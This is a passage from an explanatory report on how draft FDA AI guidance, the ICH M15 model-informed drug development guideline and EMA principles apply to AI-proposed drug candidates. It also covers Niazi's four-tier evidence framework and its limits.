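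The draft doesn't cover AI in drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to the generator that proposed K7. In effect, the FDA judges a molecule by its laboratory, animal and clinical results, regardless of how it was proposed. The draft would apply if the company later used a model to choose K7's dose or to replace an animal study.

The recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA had not made them final by mid-2026, when Drug Discovery News listed them as "still pending finalization". Several of the officials behind the agency's AI plans have left, including the commissioner and the chief AI officer, as Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the FDA's AI efforts. (Since an executive order in September 2026, the FDA (2026) has been replacing "artificial intelligence"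 with "super intelligence" in its documents, so anyone looking for updates should search for both terms.)

The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, finalised a related guideline, M15, in early 2026. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the EU in July, and FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) announced the American version in June, again as non-binding advice. M15 covers computer models in drug development generally, including machine learning. It also rates influence and consequences as low, medium or high. Under M15, companies should set their technical criteria in advance and explain why they are strict enough for the risk, which is close to preregistration.

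The two agencies also agreed on ten broad principles, published as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). One is that developers should consider interpretability and explainability along with predictive performance, but it doesn't make an explanation a condition of approval.

### A published set of risk tiers

Niazi's framework does cover drug discovery. It has four tiers, and the more a decision could affect patients, the higher the tier of evidence it requires:

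| Tier | Question | Minimum evidence includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproducibility | Does the model give stable answers? | Repeated runs, with the variation between them; saved code and settings |
| 2. Benchmarks | Does it do well on standard tests? | At least one public benchmark, with controls for leakage |
| 3. Prospective experiments | Do its new predictions hold up? | Predictions on record before the results; two independent assays where feasible; failures as well as successes |
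| 4. Clinical use | Do its predictions match what happens in patients? | Uncertainty carried through to the predicted effects in patients; a plan for monitoring the model |

The step from tier 2 to tier 3 matters because models tend to do worse on new problems than on benchmarks. Niazi gives the example of simulations that predict how much more tightly one molecule binds than another. On a standard benchmark, the typical error was around 1 kilocalorie per mole or less, which means misjudging the ratio of their binding strengths by a factor of at most about five. In eight real drug projects, the typical error ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 kilocalories per mole, or a factor of roughly 8 to 40.

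Niazi presents the tiers as a way to organise discussion, not as a regulatory standard, and no agency has endorsed them. They come from one person's reading of the literature, and there is no evidence yet that teams which follow them make fewer mistakes. The minimum for tier 3 does not require blinding, decoys, a random sample or an outside laboratory. A team could meet it by testing only its favourite molecules and having its own staff read the results. A buyer who hears that a model has "tier 3 evidence" should still ask how the team chose the molecules and who tested them.
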